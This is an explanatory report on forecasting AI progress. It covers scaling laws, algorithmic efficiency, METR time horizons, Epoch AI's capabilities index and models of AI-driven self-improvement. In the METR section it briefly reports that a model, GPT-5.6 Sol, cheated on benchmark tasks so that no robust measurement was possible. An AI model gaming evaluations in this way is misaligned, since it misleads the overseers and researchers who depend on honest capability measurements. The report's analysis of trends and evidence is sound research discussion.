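*L*<sub>∞</sub> is the unavoidable loss, and *k* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured an *α* of 0.093. Multiplying *C* by ten then multiplies the excess loss by 10<sup>−0.093</sup>, or 0.81, a reduction of 19 percent. Halving the excess loss takes

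$$2^{1/0.093} \approx 1{,}700$$

times the computing. The answer is very sensitive to the exponent, which varies with the training text and the way it is split into pieces. A well-known 2022 study by DeepMind found 0.154, which means that halving takes only 90 times the computing. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses 0.063, which raises the requirement to about 60,000 times.

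If computing grows exponentially, then under a scaling law the excess loss shrinks by a fixed percentage each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year. With an exponent of 0.093, that reduces the excess loss by 14 percent a year and halves it in 4.6 years. If the growth continues to 2030, these models could use about 3,000 times as much computing as at the start of 2026, enough to halve the excess loss slightly more than once. If computing doubled only every two years, as in the later version of Moore's law, halving the excess loss would take more than 21 years. Developers have avoided that slower pace mainly by spending more. Thompson and colleagues point out that if hardware stopped getting cheaper, the cost of further improvement would rise in proportion to the computing it required.

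A model's abilities can change a lot even when its loss falls slowly. Loss is an average over a whole text, most of which is easy to predict, so it is a poor guide to performance on hard questions. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses the scores of 809 language models released between 2022 and 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test. After allowing for the developer and the release date, it finds that ten times the computing multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.2 (an increase of 0.79 in the natural logarithm of the odds). The same increase in computing multiplies the odds of a win at chess by four. The table applies the MMLU-Pro result to a model that starts with a score of 10 percent.

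| Computing | Logarithm of the odds | Odds | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.20 | 0.11 | 10 percent |
| 10 | −1.41 | 0.24 | 20 percent |
| 100 | −0.62 | 0.54 | 35 percent |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 1.19 | 54 percent |
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.62 | 72 percent |

If computing grows exponentially, the logarithm rises in a straight line and the odds grow exponentially. The test score rises faster and faster at first, then levels off as it nears 100 percent. All three columns describe the same models, so a forecaster who extends only one could predict steady progress, accelerating progress or a plateau, depending on the column.

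### Progress from better algorithms

Computing power does little without a suitable program. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, Walsh argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Computer chess shows how much software can contribute. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second on hundreds of specialized processors, but Thompson and colleagues cite a later test suggesting that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single personal computer from 1994.

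That result is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of their own figures, in which computing accounts for 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings and everything else for only 12. Computers and algorithms both improved steadily over the same decades, so a regression that includes only computing attributes to it much of the improvement that came from algorithms. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra computing. They also have evidence that computing matters apart from algorithms. Weather forecasters, for example, run the same calculation for longer to see whether the forecast improves.

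Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 study for MIRI, was an early attempt to separate the effects of better algorithms and better hardware. It covered logic problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, scheduling and similar optimization problems, and machine learning. Gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, and they mostly came in small steps that made progress fairly smooth over the years. The data were noisy and predate modern language models.

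Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in today's AI by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level. This avoids the problem of scale, but the estimates still differ widely. Ho and colleagues' central estimate in 2025 was a sixfold reduction a year, with a range from no reduction to fiftyfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, including one for running a model instead of training it, and got about 2.5-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) looked only at running models and found about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* bases its high estimate on the model that reaches each level with the least training computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and gives a best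 guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an algorithm. Better training data also reduce the computing a model needs, and Epoch AI's article suggests that they may account for most of the gain. A small model can also learn from the output of a larger one. In one early example, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training computing. Such methods greatly reduce the computing needed to match an earlier model, but they may help the most capable models less.

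Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the training computing needed to score 15 percent on their test fell 50-fold in about two years. But the best models improved mainly because they used far more computing, which rose about 5,000-fold over the same period. Algorithmic progress shared by all developers contributed only a factor of 7.5. Computing explained 80 to 90 percent of the best models' performance.

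### Algorithms that need large computers

Dividing progress between hardware and algorithms may also be a mistake, because some algorithms bring large gains only on large computers. One study estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find the source of this gain by removing recent improvements from a small modern model, one at a time, and measuring how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements had reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing an older design, gave a 21.7-fold reduction, but the improvements overlapped, and together they gave only a 7.9-fold reduction.

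The exception was the change of design itself, from a type of neural network called the LSTM to the transformer, which researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies today's language models. At a fairly high loss, which small models can reach, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing. At a lower loss, it needed only a twenty-ninth. Its advantage grew because its scaling law had a larger exponent. If the two designs perform equally well at one unit of computing, a transformer trained with *C* units matches an LSTM trained with *f*(*C*) times as many, where

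$$f(C) = C^{\,\alpha_{\text{new}}/\alpha_{\text{old}}\,-\,1}$$

If *C* grows exponentially, *f* does too, even if nobody invents anything else. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that researchers who see the measured gain rise every year could mistakenly attribute it to a steady flow of new algorithms.

Gundlach and colleagues then extended their results to about 10<sup>22</sup> operations, the level for 2023 on the trend line for notable AI models, and found a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the transformer and from a better division of computing between making models larger and training them on more text. The benefits of both changes depend on the amount of computing. The measured rate of progress also depends on the model used as the baseline. In one example, the gain of a series of ever-larger modern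 models grew by 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but stayed at a factor of two when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The figure for 2023 depends on the measured trends holding over a further hundred-thousandfold increase in computing, because the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations each. The study also didn't test improvements in training data, or the later stages of training that teach models to reason through problems. Epoch AI makes similar criticisms in its article but accepts that dependence on scale probably explains part of the measured progress.

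If the gains from better algorithms depend on the amount of computing, then computing has mattered more than a simple division of credit between the two suggests, and a slowdown in its growth would reduce those gains as well. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at around 10<sup>16</sup> operations, a decade of better algorithms might have been worth only a factor of 20, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware doubling every two years. But growth in computing can't be the only source of progress. Epoch AI observed in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computing, and considered better data the more likely explanation.

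## Exponential or faster: trends in AI capability

A forecaster can avoid the uncertain step from computing to intelligence by measuring what AI systems can do and extending the trend. Two such measures have become standard. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete, and Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into one index. Both have risen faster since about 2024. The dispute is over whether they shifted to a faster steady rate or are still accelerating.

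### How METR measures a time horizon

METR hires professionals to do each task with the same instructions as the AI system, and takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled people with about five years' experience on average. But they start each task without prior context, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer who doesn't yet know the project. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark each attempt as a pass or a fail.

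Each model tries each task several times. METR assumes that its chance of success, *p*, falls with the human time, *t*, along a logistic curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

For each model, METR finds the *h* and *β* that best match the passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *β*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

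$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when *β* is 1, and a tenth when *β* is 0.6.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its chance of success on two-hour tasks is even overall but varies from task to task. METR first put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

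### From minutes to a working week

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the first estimate of the trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the length of tasks AI could complete with 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024. They calculated that if the trend continued and carried over to real software work, AI would within five years automate many tasks that take a person a month. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) reports that the tasks AI could complete with 80% success were much shorter, but their length doubled at about the same pace, every 213 days compared with 212.

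In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the tasks had changed. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR still used the old estimates for the earliest models.

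| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
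| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

The first five rows come from the January revision. In March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. By May models had almost reached the limit of what the task suite could measure. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and in June METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on tasks.

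In November 2026, METR published a new version with much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

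### A few long tasks

The newest horizons depend on very few tasks. In the January version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR (2026) found that about 80 percent of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. METR's David Rein, quoted in Understanding AI, stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

Estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve and tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 instead of rising. Failures on easy tasks are extremely unlikely under a steep logistic curve, so a handful of them make the fitted curve shallower, and it then crosses 50 percent at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35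 percent. Leaving out the 15 percent of tasks that are public cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a few machine learning problems on which it did very well.

*How to game the METR plot* objects that the line could rise without any general improvement. At the time, only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that separated the leading models. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons. Solving one or two more would raise a model's horizon significantly. METR's main reply is that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although the horizons were very different.

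The growth rate is less sensitive to errors in the human times than any single horizon is. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) allowed for such errors in several ways. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, while one plausible error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. As with the mislabelled costs in Nordhaus's data, multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the growth rate, but an error that grows with the length of the task would. For instance, if METR's strongest professionals did the hardest tasks, they would have finished faster than typical professionals, and growth would look too slow. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

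Errors in individual measurements also matter less over a long record. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, horizons doubled about every 4.5 months, or every 5 months using the private-task figure for Opus 4.6. But Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours. Between those two models, using the private-task figure changes the doubling time from two months to almost five. Claims about the latest acceleration therefore need much more caution than claims about the trend since 2023.

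### One line, two lines or a hyperbola

In METR's original study, which used models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR also rejected the logistic curve, because growth showed no sign of slowing.

That comparison ended just as growth picked up. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Epoch AI fitted two exponentials at the end of 2025 and found that METR's horizons had begun to grow about 40 percent faster around October 2024. With METR's January tasks, the doubling time since the start of 2024 was 89 days, less than half the long-run figure.

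This evidence doesn't settle whether the doubling time is still shrinking. Jonas Moss refitted METR's data in 2026 and found that exponential and faster-than-exponential curves fit about equally well, differing mainly in their forecasts. It is often hard to tell a one-time change in the growth rate from continuous acceleration, and this record covers only seven years.

The best-known superexponential forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. If the horizon first doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the doubling times are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. These add up to 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. This is hyperbolic growth with a *b* of about 0.15.

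Progress soon fell behind the published curve. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that the scenario's superexponential line put the 80% horizon at four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes that August. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached a little over one hour. These results are strong evidence against that curve, though a less steep hyperbola could still fit.

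The November 2026 result allows a rough out-of-sample test. The table extends each trend for one year from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours. The hyperbolic trend assumes that the doubling time fell linearly from 185 days in mid-2024 to 135 days in mid-2025 and kept falling at the same rate, which would bring it to zero in early 2028.

| Trend | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exponential since 2019 (196 days) | 19 hours |
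| Exponential since 2023 (131 days) | 37 hours |
| Exponential since 2024 (89 days) | 93 hours |
| Hyperbola | 96 hours |
| Reported for GPT-6 Astra | About 40 hours |

The exponential since 2023 came closest, and the hyperbola gave more than twice the measured value. This evidence against continuing acceleration is only mild, because the error ranges are wide. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was at the top of its range, even the slowest trend would have reached 44 hours. If it was at the bottom, the hyperbola would have reached only 51 hours. METR had also changed the tasks again.

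People who extended the long-run trend have mostly guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After seeing Opus 4.6 the following month, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours, which now looks too high for GPT-6 Astra. A related series measures horizons when a model has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Researchers using data up to April 2026 gave a median forecast that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model could solve nearly all the tasks used to measure it.

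Measuring task difficulty by human time may also distort the curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model's time horizon can therefore rise quickly over that range with little improvement in ability. This barely changes METR's overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated each model's ability separately from human time and rescaled it, the results almost matched a standard METR-style chart, so the chart may be a better record of ability than of task length. They also warn that the relationship between difficulty and human time could flatten or steepen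 again for tasks longer than the present maximum of 30 hours.

### Why a horizon can become infinite

A system could have an infinite 50% time horizon without having unlimited ability. This would happen if its success rate levelled off above 50% as tasks got longer.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* proposes a simple model in which a system has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each hour that a task would take a human. Its chance of completing a task then decays exponentially with the task's length, and the half-life is the 50% horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Halving the risk doubles the horizon, but the horizon stays finite as long as the risk doesn't change during the task.

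Now let the risk fall as the work goes on, because the system checks its results and recovers from errors. If it starts at 0.3 per hour and halves with every hour of the task, the total risk over an endless task is

$$\int_0^{\infty} 0.3 \times 2^{-t}\,dt = \frac{0.3}{\ln 2} \approx 0.43$$

The chance of success never drops below *e*<sup>−0.43</sup>, or 65 percent, so this system's 50% horizon is infinite, but its 80% horizon is only about an hour. A small improvement in checking could move a model from a long horizon to an infinite one, and the chart would then show a finite-time singularity even though nothing remarkable had happened.

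Cotra gives a more practical reason to expect something similar. Several people can't split the hour of connected thought it takes to fix one bug, but a team can usually divide a project of many months into parts. Most such projects may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, systems that reliably do 80-hour tasks could manage projects of any size, with some AIs assigning work to others. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. METR already excludes the simplest version by not counting a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task.

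A hyperbola may therefore be a sensible model of time horizons even if ability grows steadily. For the same reason, a hyperbolic fit is poor evidence for the singularity hypothesis, which is about intelligence itself.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids this problem because it doesn't convert ability into human time. It applies the Elo-like method of Ho and colleagues, in which the expected score of model *m* on test *b* is

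$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI estimates all three from the full table of results. The table has many gaps because older models such as GPT-4 aren't run on every new test, but models that took both an old test and a new one make it possible to put both tests on the same scale. The index can therefore continue after any one test reaches its ceiling. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

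At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best scores on the index had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. These two linear trends correspond roughly to two exponential trends in METR's horizons. The pace changed on the two measures half a year apart, which is a small gap with so few leading models. Both changes came close to the arrival of "reasoning" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error on problems with checkable answers).

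A sudden break in a trend is less open to the objection that the scale of intelligence is arbitrary. If a curve's slope doubles on a given day, any smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after by the same factor, so their ratio is still two. A gradual bend, however, can disappear under such a change.

The pace may have changed a second time. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that the capabilities of Anthropic's models have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The estimate relies partly on this kind of index. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found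 most informative.

Such a short record makes it hard to tell a faster pace from a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph for Anthropic and thought that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched it quite well. METR had argued only that a jump could not explain everything. There is a similar dispute about OpenAI, whose models began improving faster at predicting text around March 2026. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this to catching up, because OpenAI had failed to scale up its basic training for two years and then released two years of improvements at once. If so, the faster improvement will end once OpenAI has caught up.

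### Computation and the money behind it

The computation used to train the largest models grows about fivefold a year, a doubling every five months. Chips alone don't improve nearly that fast. At Epoch AI's rate of 30 percent a year for performance per dollar, cheaper computing accounts for only about a sixth of the growth, measured in logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln 1.3}{\ln 5} \approx 0.16$$

By this method, spending accounts for the other five-sixths. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI measured spending more directly and found a lower share. They calculated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would explain just over half of a fivefold rise. The two methods cover different years and chips, and developers have also gained speed by using less precise arithmetic and keeping their chips busier. On either estimate, increased spending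 has contributed more than cheaper hardware.

This growth can't last very long. Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from there, the largest run would cost $1 trillion around 2035, roughly 1 percent of today's world output, and more than today's entire world output by about 2041. Physical limits could constrain growth sooner, but probably not immediately. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that by 2030 there would be enough electricity and chips for a training run of about 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, some 10,000 times the amount used for GPT-4.

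If budgets stopped growing and nothing else changed, computation would double every 2.6 years, the rate at which chips get cheaper. Since capability has risen roughly with the logarithm of computation, its growth from scale would slow to about a sixth of the present rate. Better algorithms and data, or research by AI systems themselves, would have to make up the difference to keep the index on its current trend.

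A temporary shift in spending toward reinforcement learning can look like a lasting acceleration. Reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training computation, so developers could increase it much faster than their total budgets. A share that starts at 1 percent can grow at most a hundredfold, and after that reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the total budget. If this shift caused the break in 2024, capability growth should slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, unless another source of faster growth replaces it. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026 shows no such slowdown yet.

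### A sum of S-curves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, reach the opposite conclusion from those who see accelerating growth. They model the history of AI as a sum of logistic curves, one for each wave of research:

$$L(t) = a_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{3} \frac{a_i}{1 + e^{-(t - m_i)/w_i}}$$

Each wave has a ceiling *a*, a midpoint *m* when it grows fastest, and a width *w*. The third wave, deep learning, has its midpoint in 2024. Jin and colleagues expect it to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and conclude that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

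The main problem is that neither data set measures ability. In the first, *L* is the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. The second counts research papers. Developers could release fewer notable systems each year while each one improved on the last by a wider margin, or they could publish thousands of papers that don't improve AI systems.

The fit is also less decisive than it looks. The three-wave curve accounts for 99.96 percent of the variation in the total count, compared with 94.5 percent for an exponential, but it has ten adjustable parameters for 60 data points. A running total also tends to look smooth because it can never fall. The second-best curve, which comes from the study of financial crashes, has a singularity at a finite date. It does almost as well on a criterion that penalizes extra parameters, scoring 168.9 compared with 168.6, where lower is better,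 although its average percentage error is larger. The counts are therefore compatible with both levelling off and a singularity.

It is too early in 2026 to test the forecast against the rate of new systems, because the published parameters put that rate only 5 percent below its 2024 peak in mid-2026, and 36 percent below it in mid-2030. If capability growth had also peaked in 2024, METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index should have slowed by now, but both grew faster after 2024 than before. Capability could still level off later, and training budgets almost certainly will, but the counts of new systems do not give a reliable date for either.

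### Tasks that are easy to score

Both series are weighted towards tasks whose answers a computer can check, and developers can use the same kind of automatic scoring to train their models. Much valuable work can't be checked this way. In earlier studies, METR found that AI did worse on messier tasks, and that its performance dropped substantially when people judged the result as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

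METR therefore added tasks that require judgment to its November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Choosing a good research question requires similar judgment, so these weaknesses matter for any forecast in which AI takes over the design of its successors.

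In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the public trends with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, a METR-style estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal time horizon for the same model and 41 times Google's. The gap is larger when the companies' figures are compared with the horizon of the most capable model, which Naam puts at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons were about 12 and 9 minutes.

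Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was made. Naam had to derive the METR-style horizons from Epoch AI's index because METR had not measured the models directly at that success rate. Real work also includes tasks that nobody could complete as specified, whereas benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible, even a perfect system can't score above 80 percent. But neither point seems large enough to explain a factor of 33 by itself, and METR's own results on messy tasks also suggest that some of the gap is real.

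A low starting point would matter less if horizons on real work doubled as quickly as horizons on METR's tasks. A factor of 33 is only five doublings, or 18 months at the November rate. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied. That evidence covers four months at one company, and on METR's trend horizons would have doubled about once in that time.

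## Whether AI research now speeds itself up

Faster progress on benchmarks isn't enough to identify its cause. Hyperbolic growth requires a feedback in which each gain makes the next one easier, as when a larger population produced more ideas, which allowed the population to grow further. The equivalent for machine intelligence is AI that speeds up AI research. Researchers can look for this feedback directly inside the companies that build AI, without waiting for overall progress to accelerate.

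### The argument from Good to Chalmers

Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would surpass people at intellectual activities, including designing machines. Improvement could then continue without people, but it wouldn't necessarily speed up. If the first such machine built a successor 10 percent better than itself, and each later gain was half the one before, improvement would level off at about 21 percent above the first machine.

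Solomonoff modeled the idea mathematically in 1985. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) describes his model as representing a research community of people and AI systems. The community's effective size depends on how much money goes into AI and how much computing a dollar buys, so cheaper computing enlarges the community even if the budget stays the same. Under suitable assumptions, the effective size becomes infinite at a finite date.

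Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument depends on his "proportionality thesis", the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If this is true, a machine 10 percent more intelligent than its designer can build one at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the percentage gain never shrinks. The argument also depends on each generation being short. At exactly 10 percent per generation, a thousandfold gain takes 73 generations, which would mean 73 years of slow exponential growth at one generation a year.

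As evidence for the premise, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average person. He considers the difference in their design abilities fairly small, yet one designed a computer and the other would have designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that returns stay high over many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability in this example. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers. Chalmers could restate the whole argument in terms of design ability, but Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything.

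### Thorstad's case against fast growth

Thorstad also gives five general reasons for doubt. He thinks the claim that intelligence will keep growing far beyond the human level is so unlikely in advance that it needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have offered. He argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power, though the chess ratings showed that this depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. His other three reasons are that ideas get harder to find, that bottlenecks slow the whole feedback process, and that physical limits eventually stop it.

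Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries are harder to make no matter who does the research. Thorstad adds that even a slow decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement.

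The research effort would also grow over those rounds, which weakens this objection. If it doubled whenever ability doubled, it would easily outpace the rise in difficulty seen in Bloom and colleagues' chip data. Many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing returns, as Thorstad acknowledges, so the argument depends on how steeply returns diminish.

Thorstad uses the same chip data against Bostrom, who calculates the growth rate of intelligence by dividing the effort going into AI design by "recalcitrance", the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom gets hyperbolic growth by assuming that effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. He bases the second assumption on Moore's law, supposing that roughly constant effort doubled capacity every 18 months. Thorstad replies that effort rose 18-fold and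 concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

That conclusion doesn't follow for hardware on Bostrom's definition. The effort needed for a fixed percentage gain in transistor counts rose 18-fold, but the counts themselves rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so the effort needed to add one transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000. Thorstad would be right if a unit of intelligence corresponded to a fixed percentage gain in hardware, as it does when intelligence rises with the logarithm of computing. Bostrom needs a scale on which intelligence has grown roughly as fast as hardware, and he doesn't supply one.

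The bottleneck objection holds that the parts of AI research that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can go, as they do in a calculation. If nine-tenths of a calculation can be made arbitrarily fast and the rest can't be sped up at all, the whole runs at most ten times as fast. The slow parts of AI research include building chip factories and power plants. This is a good argument against Bostrom's "fast" takeoff, which lasts minutes, hours or days. It is weaker against the singularity hypothesis as a whole, because research that ran ten times as fast would fit a decade of progress into a year.

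Physical limits will certainly matter at some point. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on far less power than a data centre uses, and nobody knows how far above human intelligence the physical limit is.

### An exponential past with two possible futures

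In Kendiukhov's model, while people do the engineering, AI improves exponentially at a rate set by their fixed intelligence. Once AI reaches human level, it takes over the engineering, and its growth rate rises in proportion to its own intelligence. In one example, AI starts at a hundredth of human level and doubles every 18 months. It reaches human level in about 10 years, and its intelligence becomes infinite 2.2 years later.

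This basic model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Economists usually include it with an equation of this form:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}R^{\lambda} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

*A* is the level of the technology, *R* the research effort and *k* a constant. *λ* (lambda) measures how much adding effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances.

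Suppose that *R* grows at a steady rate *n* because companies keep hiring people and raising budgets. If technology grows faster than *λn*/*β*, *A*<sup>β</sup> outpaces *R*<sup>λ</sup> and growth slows, and if it grows more slowly than that, growth speeds up. Growth therefore settles at *λn*/*β*, which means technology grows exponentially, however strong the feedback might later become.

If AI does the research, so that *R* rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. This is the growth equation from the start of the report, with *b* equal to *λ* − *β*. Growth is hyperbolic if *λ* is greater than *β* and exponential if they are equal. If *λ* is smaller, the growth rate falls over time.

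The table shows one case on each side. In both, technology had been growing at a continuously compounded rate of 60 percent a year when AI took over.

| | *λ* = 0.6, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.4, *β* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research effort before AI takes over | 50 percent a year | 75 percent a year |
| Growth of technology before AI takes over | 60 percent a year | 60 percent a year |
| Time for the next thousandfold gain | 8.3 years | 16.6 years |
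| Time for the thousandfold gain after that | 4.2 years | 33 years |
| Long-run result | Infinite after 16.7 years | Growth keeps slowing |

At the old pace, each thousandfold gain would have taken 11.5 years. A forecaster with only the technology's record couldn't tell the two cases apart, because both show the same straight line on a semi-log plot. A long exponential record is therefore compatible with either a much faster future or a slower one.

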